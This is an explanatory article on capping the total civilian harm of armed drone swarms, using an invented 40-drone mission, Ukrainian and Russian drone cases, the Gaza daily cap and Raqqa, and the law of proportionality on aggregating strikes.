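# Limits on the total harm of a drone swarm: setting, enforcing and checking them

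## What a limit on the whole swarm is

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other and that someone directs as one unit. A commander can restrain an armed swarm by giving each drone its own rules, such as staying inside a boundary, never firing near a particular hospital, or holding fire where a strike would probably hurt too many civilians. The commander can also cap what the whole swarm does, for example the total munitions it uses or the civilian casualties it is likely to cause across a town.

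Rules for each drone do not add up to a cap on the group. Take 40 drones with one munition each, and have every drone refuse any strike that would cause more than 0.5 civilian casualties on average. If all 40 fire, each just within its rule, the average total is

40 × 0.5 = 20 civilian casualties.

Every drone has stayed within its own limit. The commander may have been willing to accept three casualties but not twenty, yet nothing loaded on any drone distinguishes between those totals.

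### Terms

An *engagement* is one use of force by one drone against one target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise uses "engage" to mean applying force to a target.

*Expected harm* is the average number of civilian casualties from an engagement, estimated beforehand. A value of 0.5 means that if the same strike were repeated many times in the same conditions, there would be about one civilian casualty for every two strikes. The multiplication above is valid because averages add, even when one strike affects the next, as long as each estimate accounts for what the other strikes have already done. The actual number on a given day could still be well above or below 20.

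A *per-drone rule* is a constraint that one drone can check from its own position, sensors and memory. A no-strike zone is the simplest example, since the drone only has to compare the target's coordinates with a stored map. The ceiling of 0.5 is another, because it concerns only the current strike. A *collective limit* is a ceiling on a total for the whole swarm, and one drone's sensors do not show what the other 39 have done.

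Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons contain both per-drone and collective limits, usually without separating them. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a study by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina for the UN's disarmament research institute, discusses a draft text on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The draft describes these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. One of its measures would confine such weapons to a defined perimeter. That is a per-drone rule, and all 40 drones can fire every munition they have without leaving the perimeter. The ICRC wants a limit on the number of strikes in a single operation, which is a collective limit when the operation involves more than one drone.

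Specialists disagree about what counts as a swarm. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes today's technology as one operator running many platforms. Two specialists in distributed systems, writing in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, say that such an arrangement is not a swarm, even with a hundred drones, and that they have seen no true swarming anywhere. The disagreement matters little for a collective limit. Whenever many weapons act on one instruction, their effects add up, and someone should have decided beforehand how large the total may get.

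### The mission

The numbers throughout come from one invented mission. A swarm of 40 drones, each with one munition, operates over a district that planners have divided into four *cells*, small areas of the map that let them count engagements by place. Every drone carries the per-drone ceiling of 0.5 expected civilian casualties per engagement. The commander adds three collective limits:

- at most 12 engagements in total;
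- at most 4 engagements in any one cell in any 60 minutes (the 60 minutes are the *time window*, the period over which the limit counts);
- a *harm budget* of 3, meaning that expected harm, added up over the whole swarm, the whole district and the whole mission, may not pass 3.

The proportionality rule of international humanitarian law underlies any such figures. As the ICRC states it, the rule bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule contains no number, and states disagree about whether to judge the advantage strike by strike or for a combined attack as a whole.

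None of the three limits follows from the other two, so one alone is not enough. Four possible hours over the district show this. Every engagement in the table stays within the ceiling of 0.5.

| What the swarm does in one hour | Engagements (limit 12) | Most in one cell (limit 4) | Expected harm (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 engagements in each cell, 0.5 each | 40, over | 10, over | 20, over |
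| 4 engagements in each cell, 0.1 each | 16, over | 4 | 1.6 |
| 12 engagements in a single cell, 0.1 each | 12 | 12, over | 1.2 |
| 3 engagements in each cell, 0.5 each | 12 | 3 | 6, over |

The first row is the opening calculation, nearly seven times over the harm budget. Each of the others breaks exactly one limit.

### What the three limits protect against

**Munitions delivered.** This is the crudest quantity to cap and the hardest to get wrong, because counting requires no estimates. The swarm's recognition software might, for example, mistake civilian trucks for military ones. The ICRC raises this risk for weapons meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, since fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. If all 40 drones run the same software, they will tend to make the same mistake, and each may log a low expected harm. The swarm would then use little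 of its harm budget, but the cap of 12 would still stop it before a thirteenth strike.

Treaty law already caps the number of munitions, though for a single weapon rather than a swarm. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban if it meets several conditions, one of which is that it holds fewer than ten explosive submunitions. The convention's reason, as quoted by the ICRC, is "to avoid indiscriminate area effects".

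In the invented mission, a cap on engagements is also a cap on munitions, since each drone carries only one munition. The two caps differ when a drone carries several. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line. One pass by one of these drones might count as a single engagement and still deliver 25 munitions, so whoever writes the limit has to specify whether it counts engagements or munitions.

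**Total civilian harm.** The harm budget limits the sum of the estimated civilian harm from every engagement, whereas a count treats a strike on a lone radar in a field the same as one beside a bus stop. If each engagement has an estimate of 0.5, the budget runs out after six, but if each has an estimate of 0.25, it lasts for all twelve. This limit directly addresses the problem in the opening calculation, where many harms, each tolerable by itself, add up to a total nobody would have approved.

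The weakness of this limit is that expected harm is hard to estimate. It depends on who is near the target at the moment of the strike, and the user of a weapon that picks its own targets doesn't know in advance where or when it will strike. The ICRC regards this as a serious obstacle to judging proportionality, and it is at least as serious an obstacle to adding up expected harm against a budget.

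**Density of engagements.** The limit per cell protects the people who live in one place. Twelve engagements spread evenly over the district leave each cell with three. The same twelve in one cell within an hour could block the roads out, cut off the water and catch people who came to help after the first strike. Estimates made one strike at a time are likely to miss such effects, because no single strike produces them. The law requires attackers to weigh indirect or "reverberating" harm that they can reasonably foresee, and the ICRC warns that these effects are many and varied in cities, where a strike may damage infrastructure that civilians depend on. A density limit keeps strikes far enough apart, in space and time, that these effects are less likely to compound, but it does not estimate them.

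### Why nobody can simply keep count

If headquarters could always reach every drone, a collective limit would be simple to enforce. One computer would keep the running totals, and each drone would request permission before firing. The computer would refuse any request that would take a total over its limit.

Drones tend to lose that link in war. *Defining Autonomy*, published in June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Makers respond by building drones that carry on without the link, but this doesn't solve the counting problem. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) says that once communications begin to fail in contested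 airspace, there may be little chance to correct bad information. Fink is the US chief executive of Swarmer, which sells swarm software, and is therefore acknowledging a limit of the kind of product the company sells.

Some drones are deliberately built without a communications link. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that searches for and selects targets with its own computer. Examples that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Without a link, an enemy cannot jam such a drone, but headquarters also cannot tell it that the total has reached 12.

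Even with perfect radio, human attention is limited too. A single strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six people, according to CSIS. At that rate, the 40 drones of the invented mission would need between 120 and 240 people. Armies want swarms largely because they need fewer people. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that swarm software had cut the crew for a standard mission from nine people to three, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry. But a smaller crew also means fewer people who might notice the total harm climbing. RUSI reports that one operator can now control 100 drones, where a 2007 study had predicted no more than five, but launching 100 drones is easier than judging each engagement as it happens.

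Even with "no central coordination", therefore, a human commander still sets the limits and launches the swarm. But when a drone is about to fire, there may be no person or machine that both knows the swarm's total and can reach that drone. Designers have to decide beforehand what the drone does in that case. Holding fire protects the collective limit but may mean abandoning the mission. If the drones continue under their own rules instead, the harm can again add up to 40 × 0.5.

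### Armed swarms in use

Small armed swarms have fought in Ukraine. Large ones, as far as public evidence goes, have not.

The same Wall Street Journal report, from September 2025, gives the most detailed account. In one night operation, as Ukrainska Pravda retells it, an operator marked out a search area and ordered the drones to attack once they found the target. One drone scouted and plotted a route, and the others attacked, choosing the exact moment to release their munitions. The officer said his unit had used the software, made by Swarmer, in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and tests had used up to 25, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

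Swarmer says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Fink and Westlake, but those missions were not necessarily swarm attacks. In Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, an AFP report from 2026, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre says that swarms are in the testing phase, and the deputy commander-in-chief thinks mass deployment is possible "in the coming years". RUSI finds no use of swarms "on any meaningful scale". It counts 117 drones in Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), so the operation was under very close human control and is a poor example of a swarm.

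In most of these accounts, a human commands at the level of the target or the area. Fink told AFP, as the Kyiv Post reports, that Swarmer's system works in two ways: the drones fly themselves to an area and pilots take over to attack, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Either way, he said, people decide what counts as a valid target. But an operator who approves a target or a search area has not approved a number of strikes, so this control matters less for a collective limit than it may seem to. The Lieber Institute makes a related point about large operations that succeed when enough drones get through. Responsibility then spreads over the whole group, and the conduct of any one drone does not show whether the operation was lawful.

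Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test from around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without a human taking part in the final decision. The journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died, traces the story to New Scientist and calls the test a one-off. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. If the account is right, the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and the only limit on the total harm was how much the ten drones could carry.

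The other case is the V2U. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and keeps developing it despite the civilian casualties it has caused. The drones appear to coordinate in groups without radio, by recognising visual markings on one another. The later CSIS paper, co-written by Bondar, is more cautious. It concludes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest. Bondar finds no evidence that another Russian project, in which a large drone would manage up to ten small ones, has been used.

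The invented mission uses 40 drones, five times as many as the largest swarm that the Ukrainian officer described in combat. But even eight drones with one munition each, all within the ceiling of 0.5, could bring expected harm to 4, which exceeds the budget of 3.

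## What happened when strikes were limited one by one but not in total

Armed swarms have not yet fought on a large enough scale to show what happens when nobody limits their total harm, so this section uses two larger, well-documented air campaigns: Israel's bombing of Gaza from October 2023 and the US-led battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017. Both were crewed or remotely directed campaigns rather than swarm attacks, and people approved the strikes. Commanders in both weighed civilian harm strike by strike. In Gaza, the military also set a limit on the daily total but withdrew it two days later.

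### The daily cap in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostage. At 1 p.m. that day an Israeli military order gave mid-ranking officers wider authority to strike in Gaza, including strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. In earlier conflicts officers could risk up to five civilian lives in a strike and on rare occasions ten, The Jerusalem Post reports. The New York Times revealed the order on 26 December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select or vet targets, according to AAP's wire report *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*.

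An order of 8 October allowed strikes on military targets to "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", according to the New York Times investigation quoted in Common Dreams' *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza*. Common Dreams adds that the order replaced an earlier limit, but doesn't give its size. The Times reported that the military removed the cap of 500 two days later. This left a limit on each strike but none on the daily total.

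The cap and the ceiling fit together by simple division. If every strike used the full ceiling, the day's cap would run out after

500 ÷ 20 = 25 strikes.

At the older ceiling of five, the same cap would have allowed 100 strikes. The cap also reset each morning, so it limited the pace of harm but not the campaign's total. Over the 25 days from 7 to 31 October, it would have permitted strikes endangering 12,500 people. The harm budget of 3 in the invented mission, by contrast, covers the whole mission and never resets.

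Both Israeli figures depended on an estimate of how many civilians were near a target. In previous campaigns the military had often watched individual buildings closely. This time, AAP reports, it frequently relied on what the newspaper called a "crude statistical model", which divided Gaza into 620 sectors and inferred the presence of civilians mainly from mobile phone use.

An estimate for a sector can be badly wrong for one building in it. Suppose phone use in a sector falls to a quarter of its normal level, and planners assume that a quarter of the usual residents remain in every building. They would then count 10 people in a block that normally houses 40. If relatives have moved in from elsewhere and 60 people are sheltering there, the estimate is too low by a factor of six. The strike is allowed under the ceiling of 20, and it counts as only 10 against the daily limit of 500. Such crowding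 was common. *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study by Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian casualties, found that when civilians died alongside family members, an average of at least 15 relatives died together.

A daily total does not protect against such an error if the same model produces every estimate. Independent mistakes would partly cancel out over 25 strikes, but a model that undercounts the people in crowded buildings does so every time, so the running total is too low by roughly the same proportion as the individual estimates.

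### What the campaign did

Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, roughly 600 a day and more than in the following eight months combined, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024). Airwars cites the Israeli military's statement that it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, or over 850 a day, whereas the highest known figure for a single day in the battle of Raqqa is 500.

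Airwars recorded 5,139 to 6,668 civilian deaths in Gaza from 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October. It had yet to publish another 200 incidents from those weeks, so even the higher figure is incomplete. Airwars compares this toll with that of March 2017 in Iraq, during the battle of Mosul, previously the deadliest month in its records.

| Minimum counts by Airwars | Iraq, March 2017 | Gaza, 7–31 October 2023 |
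|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 1,470 | 5,139 |
| Incidents that killed at least 20 | 26 | 65 |
| Civilians killed in those incidents | 1,075 | 2,146 |
| Civilians killed in smaller incidents (by subtraction) | 395 | 2,993 |

Deaths in the largest incidents doubled between the two periods, while deaths in smaller incidents rose more than sevenfold. Part of that difference may come from better records in Gaza, where sources publicly identified 90 per cent of the victims, compared with only 4 per cent in Mosul. Small incidents are the easiest to miss. In Gaza, about 58 per cent of the recorded deaths came in incidents that killed fewer than 20 people each. A ceiling of 20 would have allowed all of those incidents, even if officers had predicted every outcome perfectly and never exceeded it.

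A limit on the total is no reason to relax the limit on each strike. In the same data, incidents that killed fewer than ten people account for about 1,200 of the 5,139 deaths. A strict ceiling on each strike, set just below ten and perfectly applied, would have ruled out the incidents that caused the other three quarters, though perfect application isn't realistic and one incident may include several strikes.

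Other counts also show that the typical deadly strike was large. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note on the newspaper's use of its data, repeats the finding that 136 strikes each killed at least 15 people in October 2023. That was almost five times as many as Airwars had documented in any comparable period elsewhere. A dataset on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, gives an average of 10.1 deaths, about half the ceiling, for each air strike that harmed civilians that month. The true average was probably lower, because the dataset draws on English-language news, which tends to miss less deadly strikes when fighting is heavy.

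From November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk when attacking low-level targets, AAP reports, though its rules stayed far looser than before the war. This halved the expected harm allowed in each such strike, but the total still depended on the number of strikes. By 3 October 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted 67,075 people killed, out of a pre-war population of about 2.2 million, according to *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025). The ministry's figures do not separate civilians from fighters.

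The military answered The New York Times in a statement of about 700 words. AAP reports that it acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but maintained that its conduct had remained lawful. The Jerusalem Post quotes its description of the conflict as "unprecedented and hardly comparable" to others, which it said affected the choice of targets and which precautions were feasible. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military also noted that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership had believed Israel faced a threat to its existence. These answers concern whether the strikes were lawful and why the rules changed. Commanders can be satisfied that each strike is lawful and that the rules changed for good reason without anyone having decided how much harm the campaign may do in total.

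### Whether removing the cap made the difference

The military removed a cap and thousands of people died, but too much else changed in the same few days for the evidence to show that removing the cap caused the deaths.

The expected harm of a campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm expected from each. Several of the changes raised the number of strikes. Officers could now attack thousands of junior fighters and minor sites that earlier campaigns had mostly left alone. After the air force had worked through its list of vetted targets, the military came under pressure to find new ones quickly and turned to artificial intelligence. One system, the Gospel, produced 100 targets in a day, according to Common Dreams. If the military had struck all 100 at the ceiling of 20 civilians per strike, it would have endangered 2,000 civilians, four times the abandoned daily cap.

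Other changes raised the average harm. Officers could now attack a fighter at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of having to wait until he was alone outside. The air force used bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds. It fired far fewer "roof knocks", the warning shots that used to give residents time to leave. On a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger 100 civilians or more. Any of these changes would have increased the toll even under an unchanged daily cap, if the cap left room.

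The daily limit of 500 may have been too loose to restrain even this campaign on most days. Airwars counted at least 420 civilians killed on the deadliest day of October 2023, and its minimum count for the whole period averages about 206 a day. Both numbers are below 500, so if the military's estimates had matched these counts, the cap would have stopped few strikes or none. The comparison is rough, because the cap applied to people whom planners expected to endanger, while Airwars counts the dead and knows its count is too low.

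The military has not published its daily totals of estimated harm from 10 October onwards, which would come close to settling whether removing the cap led to more deaths. If the totals often passed 500, it probably did. If they stayed well below 500, removing the cap changed little, and the looser limits on each strike and the longer target lists account for more of the toll. The cap lasted only two days, which is too short for a useful comparison.

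The case shows only that a modern military considered a limit on cumulative civilian harm practical enough to put into an order during the first 48 hours of a war, and that it could drop the limit within two days, with no public explanation until reporters found out more than a year later.

### A cap that might be read as a quota

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, told The New York Times that mid-ranking officers might read the figure of 500 in the 8 October order as a quota they had to reach. Military officials told the newspaper that the order was a precaution intended to limit the number of strikes in a day.

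Both descriptions can be true of the same order. Its wording sets a maximum, but the officers who received it had worked under a ceiling of five civilians per strike, and their superiors now wanted many more targets attacked. They also understood 500 as the amount of harm the high command was ready to accept. The further a cap lies above what the operation needs, the more it works as permission. If a day's necessary strikes would endanger 50 people, a cap of 500 rules out none of them and may encourage officers to be less careful. If those strikes would endanger 600, somebody has to decide which ones to give up.

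Nothing in the public record shows that any officer tried to reach 500, and two days is a short time for a habit to form. Soldiers can also compete over kills when there is no cap. The Forward reports that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz quoted a source who said army units in one part of Gaza had in effect competed over how many people they killed. The army rejected the allegations, and a reservist who had served there said the Haaretz article did not reflect reality.

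Schmitt's objection is therefore a good reason to set a cap tightly and word it carefully. An order can state that every strike still needs its own justification and that any unused part of the day's limit does not carry over. The objection is a weaker reason for having no cap, because after 10 October officers no longer had a number to aim at but were still under pressure to find and strike targets quickly.

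### Raqqa in 2017

The coalition against the Islamic State attacked Raqqa, the group's de facto capital, between June and October 2017. Kurdish-led Syrian forces fought on the ground. The United States carried out about 95 per cent of the air strikes and fired all the artillery. The Pentagon later asked RAND, an American research organisation, to study the harm to civilians, and RAND published its findings in March 2022.

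RAND's central criticism of coalition forces in Raqqa was that they "focused intently on the civilian casualty risk for each strike" (quoted in Tritten, 2022, *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'*) but largely ignored the long-term effects of their actions on civilian livelihoods. RAND concluded that Raqqa suffered the most structural damage by density of any city in Syria. The battle left 60 to 80 per cent of the city uninhabitable. RAND cited UN figures of 11,000 buildings destroyed or damaged, according to The Jordan Times.

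The two halves of that criticism can both be true. A planner who checks a strike on an empty apartment block may correctly expect no casualties. The strike still destroys the homes of everyone who fled, and after thousands of such strikes they have no city to return to. Casualty estimates do not include homes, so their sum would not have revealed the destruction either. The harm budget in the invented mission also leaves out homes. The limits of 12 engagements and of four per cell in an hour partly make up for this, because they apply whatever the estimates are.

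RAND attributed the damage to how the coalition fought, not to the lack of a cap. According to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*, RAND found that encircling the city pushed enemy fighters deeper into it and made it harder for civilians to escape. The coalition kept its own ground forces small, so it lacked reliable information about who was in a building. It also carried out hurried strikes to protect its Syrian partners, whom it had given one hour of training on the law of war. Most air strikes were unplanned, according to Raqqa-SL's *Civilian Casualties*, a repost of a feature by RAND's Doug Irving. Coalition-backed fighters pinned down by snipers would call for a strike, and planners sometimes had only minutes to look for civilians.

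Several of these causes were decisions about the whole battle, which no review of a single strike could have reversed. According to CNN (2022), RAND therefore recommended a broader approach that considers how strategic choices affect the risk to civilians. A limit on total harm would have been one way to force commanders to consider this, since they would have had to stop and rethink the plan once they reached it. This is an inference from RAND's findings and was not tested in Raqqa.

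Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND also said nothing in its study should be read as accusing the coalition of violating the law of war. Whether the law requires anyone to add up harm across strikes is a separate question. By RAND's account, a force can follow its own procedures for each strike and still level most of a city.

Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) had already argued that precise weapons do not by themselves reduce civilian harm in crowded cities when the rate of fire is high. It said they may even increase total harm, because militaries become overconfident and use more of them. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020), which includes a case study of Raqqa, likewise finds that precision did not decide how much civilians suffered in urban fighting. The claim about overconfidence is hard to prove, since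 nobody knows how the same battles would have gone with cruder weapons. But if a more accurate weapon halves the harm from each strike and the force fires three times as often, total harm does rise by half.

Some American officials warn that the strict civilian protections that worked against insurgents are neither legally required nor practical in a bigger war with higher stakes, according to *The Human Factor* (2022), an article in the Texas National Security Review. The article suggests that they overstate the difficulty, and presents Raqqa and Mosul as examples of what happens when a military removes its safeguards. Israel also referred to the stakes when it explained its looser rules. Anyone who sets a collective limit should expect commanders to want it lifted when a war turns serious.

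The one cap in the Raqqa campaign was a US limit of 500 troops in Syria. Tritten reports that about 2,000 were there by the end of the battle because commanders had authority to exceed the limit if they needed to.

The official count of civilian deaths in the battle was also far too low. The Pentagon acknowledged 178, while outside organisations identified 744 and had reports of hundreds more, with some estimates reaching 1,600. In one case described by Irving, the military bombed a former school and dismissed reports of deaths because surveillance images of the wreckage showed no sign of buried civilians. Human Rights Watch then went to the site and compiled the names of 40 people killed. Records were scattered over separate computer servers, and one investigator had to fly to another country to retrieve a database. A running total based on the Pentagon's figure would have missed at least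 three quarters of the known deaths. Missing deaths would not directly affect a harm budget, which uses estimates made before each strike, but if planners never learn that earlier estimates were too low, the next ones will be too low as well.

### What carries over to swarms

The harm from individual strikes adds up in the same way whether a pilot or a drone's computer releases the munition. The total grows faster when a force selects targets faster.

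Shared errors are also a problem for drone swarms, probably a worse one. In Gaza, a single population model influenced many decisions, but an officer could in principle notice that a particular building looked full. Forty drones with the same software and the same out-of-date population map have no such check unless designers build one in. If that map halves every estimate, the swarm's estimated harm can reach its harm budget of 3 when the true expected harm is 6.

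If its designers program a swarm to strike as many targets as it can within the limits, it will tend to use up whatever the limits permit, and the cap becomes in practice the planned amount of harm. This can happen even though drones feel no pressure from superiors. The people who plan the mission can also treat the cap as a quota, as Schmitt feared the officers would.

The casualty tolls in Gaza and Raqqa are not a sound basis for estimating the casualties a drone swarm would cause. A 2,000-pound bomb can bring down an apartment building, while the small munitions on most drones cannot. Encirclement, the shortage of ground troops and the choice to attack fighters in their homes were also specific to those campaigns.

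The two cases also don't show whether a swarm could keep to a collective limit. Israeli and American commanders could communicate with the crews who carried out the strikes, so they could have added up the expected harm each day and ordered a halt, but they had no standing instruction to do so. A swarm may have such an instruction but lack the communications to carry it out. One advantage of losing contact is that a commander cannot lift the drones' limit halfway through a mission, the way the Israeli military lifted its own.

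## Whether the law requires a limit on the total

No treaty sets a maximum number of strikes or civilian casualties for a drone swarm. The proportionality rule comes closest, but it applies to "an attack", so its effect on the total depends on how many of the swarm's engagements belong to the same attack. The commander in the invented mission has to weigh the civilian harm from all twelve engagements together if they form one attack, but separately if they are twelve attacks. In the second case, few lawyers see a duty to add up the results.

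### What counts as one attack

The proportionality rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and one drone firing one munition fits that definition. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, writes that lawyers generally agree the rule is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol. Under the rule, an attacker must compare the harm expected from a specific attack with the advantage anticipated from that same attack. Read alone, the rule seems to apply to each engagement separately.

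Many states read it more broadly. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom declared when they ratified the protocol that the relevant advantage is that of the attack "considered as a whole". The United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol, have made similar statements.

The reason is that one strike's value can depend on other strikes. Destroying a single anti-aircraft site may achieve little while nearby sites still cover the same airspace. Gillard also gives a historical example, the diversionary attacks around Calais that drew German attention away from the Normandy landings in 1944. Nobody could judge the military value of those attacks without considering the landings.

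Under Gillard's test, a strike is a whole attack by itself unless its advantage depends on other acts, in which case the larger operation is the attack. The ICRC takes a similar view in its position paper on autonomous weapons, first published in October 2025. Related strikes can share their military advantage, for example when they all serve to destroy one composite target such as an air-defence system, but unrelated strikes must each be justified by their own advantage. The ICRC adds that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot treat an entire war as one attack and count victory as its advantage.

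An older legal commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, which Gillard cites, describes an attack as the coordinated violence of a specific military formation in a specific operation. This description could support the argument that everything a swarm does on one mission is a single attack, since a swarm is by definition a coordinated group. The argument is weak if the drones coordinate only to divide up search areas and avoid collisions, because the targets they hit may still have no military connection with each other.

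### Both readings applied to the mission

Suppose the twelve targets are radars and launchers in one air-defence network, and each strike has an expected harm of 0.25. The total is

12 × 0.25 = 3,

which uses up the harm budget exactly. Judged alone, the first strike might be disproportionate, because it risks civilian lives and leaves the network working. Judged as part of the whole, it may be lawful. The commander then has to decide whether disabling the network justifies an expected three civilian casualties.

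Gillard insists that anyone who assesses the advantage more broadly must assess the harm just as broadly. Otherwise a commander could weigh the value of the whole network against 0.25 casualties twelve times without ever considering the total of 3.

Under the ICRC's slightly different wording, the commander still assesses each strike, but judges its advantage in light of the whole attack. If each strike is credited only with its share of that advantage, the two methods usually agree. They can differ when one strike is much more dangerous than the rest. For example, eleven strikes might each have a harm of 0.1, and a twelfth, on a radar beside a clinic, 0.5. The total of 1.6 may look acceptable when weighed against the advantage of attacking the whole network, but the twelfth strike causes five times the harm of any other for a similar contribution. Assessing each strike shows this imbalance,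 which a single total can hide.

Now suppose the targets are armoured vehicles scattered across the district and belonging to unconnected units. Each strike again has an expected harm of 0.25.

| | Linked strikes on one network | Unrelated strikes on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage to weigh | Disabling the network | Destroying one vehicle, judged afresh each time |
| Harm to weigh after 12 strikes | 3, taken together | 0.25 each time |
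| Harm to weigh after 40 strikes | 10, taken together | 0.25 each time |

In the right-hand column, the commander never has to compare 3 or 10 with anything. If one strike is proportionate and the circumstances stay the same, the fortieth strike is proportionate too. Only the collective limits the commander chose to add would stop the swarm after twelve strikes.

Real missions may mix the two. If eight strikes hit the network and four hit unconnected vehicles, the commander has to weigh the combined harm from the eight against the value of the network. That value cannot justify harm from the other four, so the commander has to judge each of them alone.

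A limit can also interrupt a linked attack. If all fourteen sites in the network must be destroyed to disable it, a swarm capped at twelve may stop while the network still works. Civilians would then have been harmed without the attack achieving its expected advantage. Gillard notes that the weight of an advantage depends partly on how likely it is to occur. A commander who knows that the cap, jamming or lost drones may end the attack early must therefore give the advantage less weight before launch, and may have to decide not to attack.

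All this is harder when the drones choose their own targets, because the commander approves strikes whose time, place and number are unknown. The ICRC says users must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply, throughout the area and period of operation. This condition applies to each strike rather than to their sum, but it affects the per-drone ceiling. An expected harm of 0.5 might be acceptable for a strike on a long-range radar but excessive for one on a lone truck. If the drones may attack both and cannot tell which is more valuable, the ceiling has to be low enough for the truck.

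### Whether lawful strikes can become unlawful by adding up

In January 2000, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) suggested that repeated attacks on military targets might breach international law through their cumulative effect, even if most of them fall in "the grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness". The suggestion appears in paragraph 526 of the judgment in Kupreškić and others, a case about the 1993 massacre of Bosnian Muslim civilians in the village of Ahmići. The judges relied on the Martens clause, which keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the principles of humanity where no specific rule applies.

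The remark did not decide the case, because the attackers at Ahmići had targeted civilians deliberately and the judges did not need to settle how to treat incidental harm. They were also discussing doubtful attacks, not clearly lawful ones, so the remark is narrower than people sometimes assume.

A simple calculation shows why a run of doubtful strikes is more troubling than one. Suppose each of twelve strikes has an 80 per cent chance of being lawful, and the doubts are unrelated. The chance that all twelve are lawful is

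0.8¹² ≈ 0.07, or about 7 per cent.

The calculation shows only that a commander who accepts many borderline cases will almost certainly break the law at least once. It does not appear in the judgment, and it does not make a lawful strike unlawful. When drones run the same software, the doubts about their strikes are related, so one wrong assumption could make all twelve strikes unlawful.

Later in 2000, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia responded to the judges' statement. In paragraph 52 of its report, it took the view that lawful attacks do not amount to a crime merely because there are many of them. It understood the judges to be referring to an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of the military campaign.

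The committee was writing about crimes, and not every breach of the law by a state is a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. The protocol's rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", and Gillard warns against reading the criminal court's limits into it. The committee's reply therefore does not fully rule out the judges' suggestion. But Gillard finds little, if any, support for the suggestion since, and regards it as counter-intuitive that attacks that are lawful individually should become unlawful together.

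The best argument against adding up harm is that military advantage adds up too. Suppose, unrealistically, that someone could measure advantage, and that up to *k* civilian casualties are acceptable for each unit of it. Write *h* for the expected harm of a strike and *a* for its advantage. If every one of *n* strikes is proportionate, then *h* ≤ *k* × *a* for each of them, and it follows that

*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ ≤ *k* × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ).

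Twelve identical strikes bring twelve times the advantage of one strike as well as twelve times the harm. Calling the total harm excessive without counting the total advantage is a mistake, just as it is a mistake to weigh the harm of one strike against the value of a whole network.

A legal test based on the running total would also be hard to apply in practice. An officer has to know whether a strike is lawful when deciding on it, but the answer would depend on what other units had done, which the officer might not know about. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count the strikes of one day, one city or the whole war, and no treaty specifies which.

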